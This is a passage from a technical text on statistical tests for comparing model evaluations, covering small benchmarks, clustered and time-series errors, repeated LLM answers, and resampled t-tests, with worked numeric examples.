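Berry–Esseen concerns one fixed distribution. If researchers retrain both models as they collect more data, the distribution of the loss difference changes with n, and a large-sample guarantee needs a condition on the whole sequence. Cecil and Mentch (2025), in *Model Class Selection*, use uniform integrability of the standardised squared differences. With Y_n = (D − μ_n)/σ_n, the condition is

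lim (λ → ∞) limsup (n → ∞) E[Y_n² × 1{Y_n² > λ}] = 0

where 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. The average of Y_n² is always 1. The condition means that items with extreme values contribute a negligible part of that 1, so no few items dominate the variance. Cecil and Mentch prove that the variance estimate then converges to the true variance and the studentised mean to the normal curve, which keeps the type I error of a test on one train-test split at its nominal level in large samples. Bounded losses satisfy the condition as long as the variance of the difference doesn't shrink to zero.

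The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and Cecil and Mentch expect milder ones to work. For example, suppose items are scored right or wrong and the disagreement rate p falls towards zero as the training set grows. Y_n² is then about 1/p on every discordant item, so all the variance eventually comes from extreme values and uniform integrability fails. But the normal approximation still holds if np, the expected number of discordant items, keeps growing.

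### Four discordant items

Suppose models A and B answer 1,000 questions and only four are discordant, meaning that one model is right and the other wrong. B gets all four right. McNemar's statistic is z = (4 − 0)/√4 = 2.0, so the uncorrected test rejects equal risks at the 5 per cent level, with a p-value of 0.046. But if the risks are equal, each discordant question is equally likely to favour either model, and all four favour the same one with probability 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 1/8. The test therefore gives a false positive on one in eight test sets with exactly four discordant questions.

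With five discordant items, the smallest p-value the exact two-sided test can give is 2/32, or 0.0625, so it cannot reach significance at the 5 per cent level. With six, the result is significant only if all six favour the same model, which gives a p-value of 0.031.

The one-in-eight rate is consistent with Fagerland and colleagues' maximum of 5.4 per cent because their rates average over the number of discordant items. If that number averages five, the uncorrected test's overall false positive rate is about 4.6 per cent. The test never rejects with three or fewer discordant items, which offsets its excess of false positives at four. An analyst who sees exactly four discordant items still faces the one-in-eight rate.

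### One confidently wrong answer

The same problem can go unnoticed with real-valued losses. The log loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the correct answer, and it has no upper limit. Suppose A usually gives the correct answer a probability of 0.80 and B gives it 0.82, a loss difference of 0.025 in B's favour. On a rare kind of question, B gives the correct answer a probability of one in a million and has a loss of 13.8, while A's loss is still 0.22.

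If one such question appears among 100, the mean difference is −0.11, in A's favour, although B did better on the other 99. That question accounts for 99 per cent of the sum of squared deviations. z is only −0.82, so the test doesn't reject the null hypothesis. When one question dominates both the mean and the standard error, their ratio, z, is close to 1 or −1 however large the difference on that question is.

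As in the earlier sign-flip example, the false positives come from test sets that miss the rare questions. The two risks are equal if rare questions make up one in 551 of the population. The z-test's false positive rate is then about 83 per cent with 100 questions, 17 per cent with 1,000, and 6 per cent with 10,000, which include 18 rare questions on average.

The quantity (ΣD_i²)²/ΣD_i⁴ is a rough count of the informative items. For right-or-wrong scores it equals the number of discordant items, and for the 100 questions above it is almost exactly 1. An analyst cannot use it to detect rare items that the test set missed. Capping the loss limits how much any one item can affect the result, but the test then compares the models on a different measure of risk. If the analyst treats every probability below 1 per cent as 1 per cent, B has the lower risk in this example.

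### Intervals for small language model benchmarks

Many benchmarks for language models have only tens of items, because expert questions are expensive to write. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue that confidence intervals based on the central limit theorem work for benchmarks with thousands of items but are usually too narrow for small ones. Their title puts the limit at "a few hundred datapoints", but they deliberately don't name an exact threshold.

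In their simplest simulation, they drew 100 true accuracies uniformly between 0 and 1. For each accuracy, they generated 200 test sets of right-or-wrong answers at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 items). They then measured coverage, the share of intervals that contain the true accuracy. With 100 items, the nominal 95 per cent normal interval had 92.5 per cent coverage. Direct calculation for the same set-up gives coverage of about 87 per cent with 30 items, 77 per cent with 10 and 50 per cent with 3.

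Most of this shortfall comes from test sets on which the model gets every item right or every item wrong. The estimated standard error is then zero, so the interval has no width. If accuracies are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, this happens in 2/(n + 1) of test sets of n items, or 18 per cent at 10 items and 2 per cent at 100.

For a single model, Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson score interval or a Bayesian interval. The Wilson interval is a standard formula that doesn't shrink to zero width when the model gets every answer right or every answer wrong. The Bayesian interval starts from a uniform prior, which treats all accuracies as equally plausible. After c correct and w wrong answers, the accuracy has a Beta(1 + c, 1 + w) distribution, and the interval is the middle 95 per cent of it. For 20 correct answers out of 20, the normal interval has zero width at 100 per cent,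 while the Bayesian interval runs from 84 to 99.9 per cent.

In their paired experiment, Bowyer and colleagues drew the two models' accuracies independently and uniformly, and drew a correlation that was usually positive. Each item was a pair of correlated normal values, and a model got the item right if its value was above zero. Non-Bayesian intervals for the difference in accuracy again contained the true difference much too rarely in small samples. They recommend a paired Bayesian interval, which is computed by drawing 10,000 combinations of two accuracies and a correlation from the prior, weighting each by how well it predicts the observed two-by-two table, resampling them by weight and taking the middle 95 per cent of the differences in accuracy. They also consider an unpaired Bayesian interval reasonable and easier to program, although it is generally less accurate.

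### From coverage to type I error

A test that rejects when a 95 per cent interval excludes zero has a false positive rate of one minus the interval's coverage, but only when the true difference is zero. In the paired experiment the two accuracies were almost never equal and differed by 33 percentage points on average, so we can learn little about false positives from its coverage figures. When Bowyer and colleagues fixed the two accuracies at the same value, the paired normal and Bayesian intervals had very similar coverage. The Bayesian interval's advantage appeared as the gap between the models grew.

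Zero-width intervals explain part of this. If two models agree on every test item, the normal interval for their difference in accuracy shrinks to the single point zero. This is correct only if their true accuracies are equal.

In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) measured both quantities in simulations with 15 to 100 items. The table shows averages for paired differences across the simulated scenarios with right-or-wrong scores, at a nominal level of 5 per cent.

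| Interval for the difference | Coverage | Type I error |
|---|---|---|
| Percentile bootstrap | 78.1% | 2.3% |
| Bowyer and colleagues' paired Bayesian | 97.4% | 2.3% |
| Bonett–Price | 97.9% | 1.2% |

The first two methods have the same type I error, although their coverage differs by 19 points. Bowyer and colleagues' advice is therefore sound for estimating how large a gap is, but their results are weak evidence that the paired normal test gives too many false positives.

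Arawjo prefers the Bonett–Price interval, a normal interval that adds one imaginary item to each of the two discordant counts. In the 4–0 example it gives a ratio of about 4/√6 = 1.63 and doesn't reject. It had better worst-case coverage than the paired Bayesian method and runs much faster, but it had less power (20 per cent against 24 per cent). Arawjo also found that the Bayesian method deteriorates beyond about 125 items. A likely reason is that fewer of the 10,000 prior draws fit the data as the data become more informative.

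In Arawjo's simulations, the ordinary t interval did well for continuous scores between 0 and 1, with 94.9 per cent coverage and a type I error of 5.0 per cent. When there was no true difference, the models drew their scores from the same distribution, which makes the differences symmetric about zero. The t-test has most trouble when the models have equal risks but the differences are skewed, so these results don't settle cases like the log-loss example.

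In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report from the US standards agency NIST, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) instead fit an explicit model of the benchmark that estimates how difficult each item is. This can give more precise answers if the model's assumptions hold. Arawjo reports that they, too, warn that very small benchmarks limit any frequentist method.

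### Where the bootstrap helps

The bootstrap, which resamples the test items, captures skewness visible in the data and works for scores that have no simple standard error formula. In moderately large samples, a studentised bootstrap, which recomputes the mean and its standard error in every resample, can correct for skewness better than the t distribution. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* recommends the simpler percentile bootstrap for graded scores. In its simulations with 500 right-or-wrong items, the percentile bootstrap's false positive rate stayed within 0.9 percentage points of 5 per cent.

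But the bootstrap cannot resample an item that the test set never contained, so it fails on the log-loss example as the z-test does. Like the z-test, it is also unreliable when few items are discordant. If four of 1,000 items are discordant and all favour B, only a resample that misses all four shows no advantage for B, which happens with probability (1 − 4/1,000)^1,000, or 1.8 per cent. A 95 per cent percentile interval cuts off 2.5 per cent at each end, so it excludes zero and the test rejects, giving the same one-in-eight false positive rate as the z-test.

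The Bayesian bootstrap is worse because it gives every item a random positive weight instead of drawing items with replacement, so no resample omits a discordant item. A single discordant item is then enough to make the interval exclude zero. The Bayesian bootstrap's type I error rate was 28 per cent in Arawjo's right-or-wrong scenarios.

Arawjo advises against using any bootstrap interval with fewer than 100 items. That advice is based partly on simulations of deliberately extreme scenarios, such as one model winning nearly every discordant item. In those simulations, the percentile bootstrap interval covered the true difference 89 per cent of the time at 100 items. On samples from real benchmarks, its coverage was 83 per cent at 15 items but 95.5 per cent at 100.

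### Tests that hold at any sample size

No test can be both useful and valid at every sample size without some assumption about the losses. Bahadur and Savage proved in 1956 that if the distribution can be anything with a finite mean, a test about that mean has no more power than its maximum false positive rate. The log-loss example shows why, since an item too rare to appear in the sample can still have a large enough loss to reverse the comparison.

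Such items cannot occur with right-or-wrong scores, which is why the exact McNemar test works. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) uses it because some of its test subsets have as few as 47 pairs and may contain few discordant ones. In larger samples, the exact test loses only a little power. In the simulations with 500 items, its median power was 76 per cent, against 79 per cent for the uncorrected test. The two tests can disagree even with 10,042 questions. For one pair of models, *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* gets p = 0.049 from the uncorrected test and 0.054 from the exact one.

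For real-valued losses with known limits, an analyst can use an empirical Bernstein bound. If the differences lie in an interval of length R, the version that Maurer and Pontil proved in 2009 guarantees, with probability at least 1 − δ, that the true mean exceeds the sample mean by no more than

s√(2 ln(2/δ)/n) + 7R ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1))

The first term resembles the usual margin of error. The second allows for rare, large differences that the sample may have missed, and it shrinks faster, roughly in proportion to 1/n. For losses between 0 and 1, R is 2. A two-sided 5 per cent test uses δ = 0.025 on each side and rejects when the mean difference is further from zero than 2.96s/√n + 20.5/(n − 1).

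The earlier example with a 60–40 split among 1,000 questions had a gap of 2.0 points, just enough for the z-test to reject. The Bernstein test would reject only if the gap were 5.0 points, or if there were about 4,000 questions with the same gap and variance. In very large samples, it needs about 2.3 times as many questions as the z-test.

The next table compares the methods on 1,000 right-or-wrong items when every discordant item favours the same model. The last column gives the probability of a split this one-sided, given the number of discordant items, if the two models have equal risk.

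| Two-sided 5% method | Smallest split that rejects | Chance under equal risks |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian bootstrap | 1–0 | 100% |
| z-test, uncorrected McNemar test, percentile bootstrap | 4–0 | 12.5% |
| Mid-p McNemar test | 5–0 | 6.25% |
| Exact McNemar test, Bonett–Price interval | 6–0 | 3.1% |
| Empirical Bernstein bound | 39–0 | less than one in a billion |

The Bernstein bound is useful when losses are bounded but take many values. For right-or-wrong scores, the exact test is a better choice because it gives the same guarantee with far more power.

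Universal inference replaces the limits on the loss with a condition on an exponential moment. Cecil and Mentch's version compares two trained models, and its null hypothesis is that A is at least as good as B. The condition is E[exp(ωD)] ≤ 1, where ω is a positive number fixed in advance. The test rejects the null hypothesis if exp(ωΣD_i) exceeds 1/α, which is 20 at the 5 per cent level.

Because the items are independent, the expectation of exp(ωΣD_i) is the product of the n separate expectations, each at most 1, so it is also at most 1. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity with an expectation of at most 1 can exceed 20 at most one time in twenty, since otherwise those cases alone would push its average above 1. Neither step uses a normal approximation, so the guarantee holds for any n.

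Two models with equal risks violate this condition if D varies at all, because the exponential function curves upwards and E[exp(ωD)] is therefore greater than 1 for every positive ω. For small ω, A has to be better than B by about ωσ²/2 to satisfy the condition. With log loss and ω = 1, exp(D) is B's probability for the observed answer divided by A's. This ratio averages at most 1 if A's probabilities are the true ones, so the condition holds in that case. But the hypothesis that A's probabilities are true is much stronger than the null hypothesis of equal risk.

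To test whether two models have equal risks when losses lie between 0 and 1, an analyst can instead multiply factors of 1 + λD_i, with λ fixed in advance between 0 and 1. Each factor has expectation 1 when the risks are equal, so Markov's inequality applies again. For the 60–40 split, even λ = 0.2, the best choice in hindsight, gives a product of only 7.5. That is short of 20, though the exact one-sided p-value is 0.028.

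Cecil and Mentch compared the power of universal inference with that of normal-theory tests by simulating a choice between linear regression and random forests, with 200 to 1,000 observations. They tuned ω on data simulated under the null hypothesis, which gave universal inference an advantage it would not have in practice. The cross-validated normal test was still more powerful at most strengths of the nonlinear signal, although this may be partly because it tests on every observation instead of half of them.

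## What if test items are related or a model's answers vary between runs?

Every test so far, including the exact ones, requires the loss differences to be independent. But items often come in groups, such as ten questions about one passage, and neighbouring items in a time series tend to be similar. If the loss differences are positively correlated, s/√n is too small and the test rejects true null hypotheses too often, however large the test set is. Language models can also answer the same question differently each time, which tempts analysts to count repeated answers as extra data.

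### Ten photographs per patient

Suppose the laboratory's 1,000 photographs come from 100 patients, ten from each. If one patient's slide took up the stain in an unusual way that misleads A more than B, all ten of that patient's loss differences will tend to favour B. Let σ² be the variance of a single loss difference, m the number of photographs per patient, and ρ the correlation between two loss differences from the same patient. The sum of one patient's differences has m variance terms and m(m − 1) covariance terms, so its variance is

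mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ² = mσ²(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Different patients are independent, so the variances of the n/m patient sums add up. Dividing the total by n² gives the variance of the mean:

Var(D̄) = (σ²/n) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

The usual formula estimates only σ²/n, which omits a factor of 3.7 when m = 10 and ρ = 0.3. The standard error is therefore too small by a factor of √3.7, or about 1.9. Under the null hypothesis, z then has a standard deviation of 1.9 instead of 1 and lies beyond ±1.96 about 31 per cent of the time, a rate that would be the same with 10,000 patients.

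The 1,000 photographs carry as much information as 1,000/3.7 ≈ 270 independent ones. Taking more photographs of the same 100 patients would help only a little, because no number of them can carry more information than 100/0.3 ≈ 333 independent photographs.

The ρ in this formula is the correlation between loss differences, which can be much lower than the correlation between losses. For example, if a blurred slide raises both classifiers' losses equally, the increase cancels out of the difference.

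### Clustered standard errors

The usual repair is a clustered standard error, which social scientists developed for grouped data. Miller gives a version for paired differences between language models. In the notation used here it is

SE = (1/n) × √( Σ_c ( Σ_(i in c) (D_i − D̄) )² )

where c runs over the groups, or clusters. The analyst subtracts the overall mean from every loss difference, adds up the results within each group, squares each group's total, adds the squares, takes the square root and divides by n. Squaring a group's total produces the product of every pair of deviations in that group, and these products estimate the covariances that s² leaves out. The formula omits products between groups because independent groups have no covariance. It needs no estimate of ρ, and the groups may differ in size.

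The earlier example of 1,000 questions, with 60 that only A got wrong and 40 that only B got wrong, gave z = 2.0. Suppose now that the questions concern 100 passages, with ten questions each. A alone fails five questions on each of 12 passages, B alone fails five on each of 8 passages, and the other 80 passages have no discordant items. The group totals are 4.8, −5.2 and −0.2, and the clustered standard error is 0.0223 instead of 0.0100. z is now about 0.9 and p about 0.37, because the evidence for B is only a split of 12 passages to 8.

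Miller calculated both kinds of standard error for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H have several questions about each passage, and MGSM has 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages. His ratios are for one model's score, so the last column below assumes that loss differences have the same ratio.

| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Clustered SE ÷ usual SE | False positives at nominal 5% |
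|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | 52% |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | 30% |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | 7% |

The MGSM ratio implies a within-group correlation of about 0.28, close to the one in the patient example. The false positive rates for actual model pairs may well be lower than those in the table, because shared difficulty partly cancels in a paired comparison.

A sign-flip test should also treat each group of related items as one unit, flipping all the differences in a group together, and a bootstrap should resample whole groups. For example, two of the question sets in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* each have 30 questions, with six paraphrases of each question, and the bootstrap resamples the 30 questions rather than the 180 paraphrases. For more than two models, *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model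 Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) fits one random-effects model that includes Miller's paired and clustered estimates as special cases.

Clustered standard errors are reliable only when there are many groups. With few groups, the variance estimate is noisy and tends to be too low, so the normal cut-off of 1.96 that Miller uses gives too many false positives. For equal-sized groups with normally distributed averages, the false positive rate at the nominal 5 per cent level is about 15 per cent with 5 groups, 10 per cent with 10 and 6 per cent with 30. In that case, the simplest fix is to average the loss differences within each group and run a t-test on the averages, which is exact under those conditions. If one group is much larger than the others, it can dominate the estimate, and neither method is reliable.

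Bowyer and colleagues' warning about small benchmarks therefore applies to the number of groups, so a benchmark with 2,000 questions about 12 documents counts as small.

### Forecasts and other losses ordered in time

Time series don't divide into separate groups. Suppose that every quarter, two models forecast unemployment one year ahead. An unexpected recession can spoil four forecasts in a row, because the years they cover overlap. Loss differences close together in time are then correlated, and the correlation usually fades as the time between them grows.

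The autocovariance γ_j is the covariance between loss differences j periods apart. Over T periods, the variance of the mean is approximately ω²/T, where

ω² = γ_0 + 2(γ_1 + γ_2 + γ_3 + …)

is called the long-run variance. The first term is the ordinary variance, and the 2 appears because each difference has neighbours on both sides. If the correlation between neighbours is 0.5 and halves with every further step, ω² is three times γ_0. A nominal 5 per cent test that used γ_0 alone would reject a true null hypothesis about 26 per cent of the time.

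The Diebold–Mariano test, which economists have used since 1995, replaces s with an estimate of ω. Its statistic is √T × D̄/ω̂, which in large samples follows the standard normal distribution when the two forecasters have equal expected loss. The test works with any loss function. The analyst estimates the autocovariance at lag j by averaging the products of deviations j periods apart, but cannot use every lag, because the longest ones have only a few products to average. For forecasts made h periods ahead, the test stops at lag h − 1, because if the forecasts are optimal, errors h or more periods apart have no unforeseen shocks in common. Quarterly forecasts made a year ahead therefore need three autocovariances.

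In small samples the test rejects too often, because ω̂² is noisy and tends to be too low. Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold (1997), in *Testing the equality of prediction mean squared errors*, proposed the standard correction. It multiplies the statistic by

√( (T + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/T) / T )

and compares the result with Student's t distribution with T − 1 degrees of freedom. For 40 forecasts made four periods ahead, the factor is 0.91. A statistic of 2.10, which is significant against the normal cut-off of 1.96, shrinks to 1.92 and falls short of the new cut-off of 2.02.

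The correction cannot help when the estimated variance is negative, which can happen when sample autocovariances are large and negative. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, simulated forecasts made six periods ahead. About 20 per cent of samples with 16 forecasts gave a negative estimate, as did over 40 per cent of samples with eight. Diebold and Mariano had suggested treating a negative estimate as zero, which means automatically rejecting the null hypothesis of equal accuracy. In the simulations, this raised the false positive rate of a nominal 10 per cent test to nearly 50 per cent in the worst cases. Never rejecting when the estimate was negative reduced the worst rates to about 16 per cent.

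Stopping at lag h − 1 is also risky when the forecasts are not optimal. For one-step forecasts, the rule leaves out every autocovariance, even if the errors are correlated. In *Comparing predictive accuracy in small samples using fixed-smoothing asymptotics*, Coroneo and Iacone (2020) simulated samples of 120 such forecasts with an error autocorrelation of 0.8, and the nominal 5 per cent test rejected a true null hypothesis 13 per cent of the time. They also compared professional forecasters' estimates of current-quarter US unemployment with a simple no-change forecast over the 40 quarters from 2007 to 2016. Neighbouring loss differences had a correlation of 0.67, and the statistic was 2.83 with the ordinary variance but 1.81 with an estimate that included autocovariances.

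Coroneo and Iacone allow for the noise in the variance estimate by raising the cut-off. One version of their method breaks the series of loss differences into waves of different frequencies, estimates ω² from the k slowest, and uses a t distribution with 2k degrees of freedom. With 40 forecasts, k is 3 and the 5 per cent cut-off is 2.45. In simulations by Harvey and colleagues, this method's false positive rate stayed below 12 per cent at a nominal 10 per cent, except when there were only eight forecasts and the errors were strongly correlated. For one-step forecasts with uncorrelated errors, Harvey and colleagues still prefer the corrected Diebold–Mariano test, which has more power.

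The opposite error occurs if the true mean difference changes over time, for example because B is better in calm years and A in crises. Harvey, Leybourne and Zu show that the variance estimate then grows without limit, so the standard test's false positive rate falls to zero and it can miss real differences. The test compares forecasts, but Diebold complains in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy Twenty Years Later* that researchers often use it to compare the models behind them, a use closer to the best-predictor claim.

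### Noise from the questions and noise from the answers

Language models usually generate answers with some randomness, so a second run on the same questions gives a different score. Wang separates this prediction noise from data noise, which comes from the particular questions in the benchmark. For a loss difference D on a random question x, the law of total variance gives

Var(D) = Var_x(E[D | x]) + E_x(Var[D | x])

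The first term, the data variance, measures how much the expected difference between the models varies from question to question. The second, the prediction variance, is the average variance of the difference when both models answer one question repeatedly. For example, if A fails a question 40 per cent of the time and B fails it 30 per cent of the time, the expected difference is 0.1. The two models' answers are independent once the question is fixed, so their variances add, and the prediction variance on that question is 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.45.

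If each model answers every question K times and the analyst averages the answers, the variance of the mean loss difference is

(data variance + prediction variance/K)/n

Repeated answers therefore reduce prediction noise but leave data noise alone, and only more questions reduce both.

Wang measured these quantities for many pairs of models. For MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, Wang used about 1,000 answers per model to each problem. The data part of the standard error was typically less than half the prediction part, and the prediction part was usually larger on other benchmarks too. Averaging can therefore add a lot of power. On HumanEval, it reduces the lead a model typically needs for a significant paired result from about 8 points to between 2 and 4.

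Wang's most striking case compares two training runs that start from the same checkpoint, tested on 500 software tasks from SWE-bench Verified. With one answer per task, z was 1.7, and averaging each task's results over five consecutive checkpoints raised it to 3.5. The data part of the standard error was only about a sixth of the prediction part, so averaging five results should roughly double z, as it did. However, this averaging compares two stretches of training rather than two fixed models.

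To estimate the data variance alone, an analyst has to subtract the prediction noise that remains in averages of K answers. In Wang's trials with five answers per question, skipping this correction left a typical error of 70 per cent, even with 2,000 questions. Analysts shouldn't make this subtraction in a significance test, because the test depends on the total noise in the question averages, which their ordinary sample variance already estimates.

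Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random the answers are, is a poor substitute for averaging. Miller gives an example in which a model's chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The data variance is 1/12 and the prediction variance is 1/6. At temperature zero, the model always gives the answer it is more likely to choose, so the prediction variance disappears, but the data variance triples to 1/4 and the total is unchanged. Wang found a similar pattern on CRUXEval, a code-reasoning benchmark. Most of the noise was prediction noise at a temperature of 0.8 and data noise at a temperature of 0.2, but the total was similar.

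Whether data noise belongs in the standard error depends on the claim. Keller and colleagues distinguish accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly on the fixed questions but not on the wider population. For a claim about the fixed questions alone, only prediction noise matters, and the usual standard error is too large. The trained-model claim concerns new questions, so its test must include both kinds of noise. The spread of scores across repeated runs of the benchmark leaves out data noise. If each model gives the same answers on every run, that spread is zero, even when one model got 52 of 100 questions right and the other got 50.

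### Ten answers are not ten questions

Suppose an analyst collects ten answers per model to each of 500 questions and enters all 5,000 loss differences into a paired z-test. Differences on the same question are correlated because they share that question's expected value. Their correlation, ρ, is the data variance's share of the total variance. As with grouped items, the usual formula understates the variance of the mean difference by a factor of 1 + (K − 1)ρ, where K, the number of answers per model to each question, replaces the group size m.

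Suppose the data variance is one quarter of the prediction variance, so that ρ = 0.2. A nominal 5 per cent test that treats answers as independent items then rejects a true null hypothesis 24 per cent of the time with ten answers per question, and 67 per cent of the time with 100. An analyst who uses this test can therefore make almost any comparison significant by running the models more times.

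The analyst can correct for this by averaging the K loss differences for each question and testing the n averages, or by using a clustered standard error with each question as a group. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, treats repeated answers to a question as a cluster. If the questions come in groups, such as several per passage, the analyst should cluster by passage. This accounts for both kinds of dependence, since all the answers to a question belong to the same passage.

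### Prompts, judges and software

Even when a comparison handles related questions and repeated answers correctly, it usually relies on only one wording of the instructions and one way of scoring. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) measures how much these choices matter. In the April 2026 version, the usual standard error was 57 per cent too small on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, and 43 per cent too small in a study of safety ratings. *A Calibrated Instrument* quotes Messing's range as 40 to 60 per cent. If the standard error of a loss difference were too small by that much, a nominal 5 per cent test would have a false positive rate of 24 to 43 per cent.

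Most of these percentages concern single scores, and they include sources of variation that a particular claim may not involve, so they don't estimate how often published comparisons go wrong. In the safety study, three language-model judges rated 141 replies under five prompt wordings and three temperatures, eight times each. Disagreement between judges about which replies were safe accounted for the largest part of the variance, 44 per cent, while prompt wording accounted for 4 per cent. An analysis must include that disagreement if the claim is about how judges in general would rate safety, but not if it is about one named judge's ratings.

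For the broader claim, collecting more items under one set-up makes confidence intervals less reliable. In Messing's simulated judgments of matches from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose the better of two models' answers, the target was the average result over three judges and five prompt wordings. Nominal 95 per cent intervals from a single judge and wording did reasonably well with 100 matches. With 2,000, they contained the target only 78 per cent of the time because they had narrowed around the result for that one judge and wording.

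Pairing also removes some of this variation. A strict judge who marks both models down equally doesn't change the difference between their scores, so only effects that vary between models matter. Messing estimated such an effect on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that models carry out by typing computer commands. The programs that connect a model to the computer, called harnesses, helped some models more than others, with a standard deviation of 3.5 points. If these effects are independent across models, the gap between two models under one harness has a standard deviation of at least 4.9 points, however many tasks there are. Claiming that one model is better across harnesses in general would therefore require a lead of nearly ten points. The leaderboard's intervals, which reflect only reruns of the same tasks, separated 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models, while Messing's wider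 intervals separated none.

### Comparing a model with itself

An analyst can apply the same-model check from *A Calibrated Instrument* to any testing procedure by running one model twice, labelling the runs A and B, and comparing them. Both runs have the same risk, so a valid 5 per cent test should reject about 5 per cent of the time.

One comparison can't measure a false positive rate, so the analyst needs many, each with fresh answers. In 100 independent comparisons, a correct test produces ten or more rejections only about 3 per cent of the time. But a test with a true false positive rate of 10 per cent produces five or fewer about 6 per cent of the time, so even 100 comparisons can miss a moderate excess. Wang warns that if the same pool of answers serves for both runs, the standard formula underestimates the paired variance because it matches some answers with themselves.

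The check can expose errors that affect a whole run, such as a change of judge or a server fault that spoils many answers at once. It can also show that a test is too strict. In Miller's example with variances of 1/12 and 1/6, an unpaired 5 per cent test comparing a model with itself would reject only about 1.6 per cent of the time.

Comparing two runs of the same model cannot reveal most of the problems in this section, because both runs have the same expected loss on every question. The data variance of their difference is therefore zero. If the answers are independent, so are the loss differences, even for ten questions about the same passage. A test that treats questions about the same passage as independent will therefore pass this check. So will a test that counts 100 answers to one question as 100 items, although it can have a 67 per cent false positive rate when comparing two different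 models. Standard errors based only on reruns will also pass. If the model always gives the same answer, every difference is zero and the analyst learns nothing from the check.

Wang also compared models that differed only in their training seeds. Significant differences occurred more often than the nominal rate on one benchmark and less often on another. But, as with the laboratory's identical programs, the models' risks may truly differ, so an excess of rejections doesn't show that the test is invalid.

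An analyst can check for dependence between items by taking the loss differences between the two models and repeatedly flipping the signs of whole groups of items at random. This removes any consistent advantage but keeps the correlations within groups. In the example with 12 passages against 8, the ordinary paired z-test rejects on 50 per cent of the flipped data sets, so it is unsuitable for that benchmark. The method only works if the analyst knows which items belong together.

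## Why do t-tests over repeated train-test splits reject too often?

Researchers with little data often compare two training methods by splitting one data set many times, training a model with each method on every split and running a t-test on the results. The splits reuse the same examples, so their results tend to err in the same direction. The t-test treats the results as independent, which makes its standard error too small, and more splits make this underestimate worse.

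### Thirty splits of 300 photographs

Suppose the laboratory has only 300 labelled photographs and wants to know which of two training methods works better with 200 training photographs. It might do the following:

1. Choose 200 photographs at random for training and keep the other 100 for testing.
2. Train both methods on the 200, test both on the 100, and record the mean loss difference.
3. Repeat these steps with new random splits until there are J = 30 mean differences.
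4. Divide the average of the 30 values by S/√30, where S is their standard deviation, and compare the ratio with Student's t distribution with 29 degrees of freedom.

This procedure, the resampled t-test, would be correct if the laboratory collected 300 new photographs for every split. But the splits all reuse the same 300, so on average any two test sets share 33 photographs and any two training sets share 133. If these 300 photographs happen to suit method B, most of the 30 splits will favour B.

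Nadeau and Bengio (1999), in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, prove a short lemma that shows how large the error is. Suppose each of the J mean differences has variance δ, and any two of them have correlation ρ. Each value then behaves like the sum of a shared part with variance ρδ, which is the same in every split, and a private part with variance (1 − ρ)δ, which is uncorrelated between splits. The sample variance S² measures how far the values lie from their own average. The shared part moves all the values equally, so it cancels out:

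E[S²] = δ(1 − ρ)

Averaging the J values shrinks the private part but not the shared part:

Var(average) = δ(ρ + (1 − ρ)/J)

The t-test uses S²/J to estimate this variance, and the expected value of S²/J is only δ(1 − ρ)/J. The true variance is larger by a factor of

1 + Jρ/(1 − ρ)

With two-thirds of the data used for training, a reasonable first guess for ρ is 1/3, for reasons explained below. With 30 splits, the factor is then 1 + 30 × 0.5 = 16, so the t-value is typically four times too large. A nominal 5 per cent test then rejects a true null hypothesis about 61 per cent of the time. If ρ were only 0.15, the test would still reject it about 42 per cent of the time.

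The next table shows how the false positive rate grows with the number of splits, for ρ = 1/3 and normally distributed values.

| Splits (J) | Variance too small by a factor of | False positives at nominal 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 7% |
| 5 | 3.5 | 21% |
| 10 | 6 | 38% |
| 30 | 16 | 61% |
| 100 | 51 | 78% |
| 1,000 | 501 | 93% |

The resampled t-test is valid for a narrower question. Nadeau and Bengio compare the J results to draws from a hat that contains the result of every possible split of this one data set. S/√J is a good standard error for the average of all the results in the hat. The laboratory could estimate that average as precisely as it liked by running more splits. But the average describes only these 300 photographs, so the laboratory still wouldn't know how the methods compare on other data sets of the same size.

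Bootstrapping the procedure doesn't help, because every rerun of the 30 splits uses the same 300 photographs. Nadeau and Bengio show that measuring how much the averages vary across reruns understates the variance by the same factor.

### Dietterich's five tests

Dietterich found the problem by experiment a year before the lemma explained it. He compared five tests of the training-method claim. Two of them, McNemar's test and the unpaired test (which he called the difference of two proportions), use a single split. The third is the resampled t-test.

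The fourth is the cross-validated t-test. Ten-fold cross-validation divides the data into ten equal parts, or folds, trains ten times, each time on nine folds, and tests on the one left out. The t-test then treats the ten mean differences as independent. The fifth, which Dietterich designed, is the 5×2 cross-validation test.

He first ran a simulation with artificial patterns of error, which let him make two algorithms exactly equal. He described the simulation as somewhat idealised because it left out some effects of varying the training data. He therefore repeated the comparison with the decision-tree and nearest-neighbour programs described earlier, and measured power as well as type I error. He dropped the resampled t-test after the simulation because its type I error was so high and it took so much computing.

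| Test | Training runs per method | Type I error | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaired test | 1 | Too high in some simulations, acceptable with real programs | Low |
| McNemar's test | 1 | Low | Slightly below the 5×2 test |
| Resampled t-test | J, often 30 | Very high | Not pursued |
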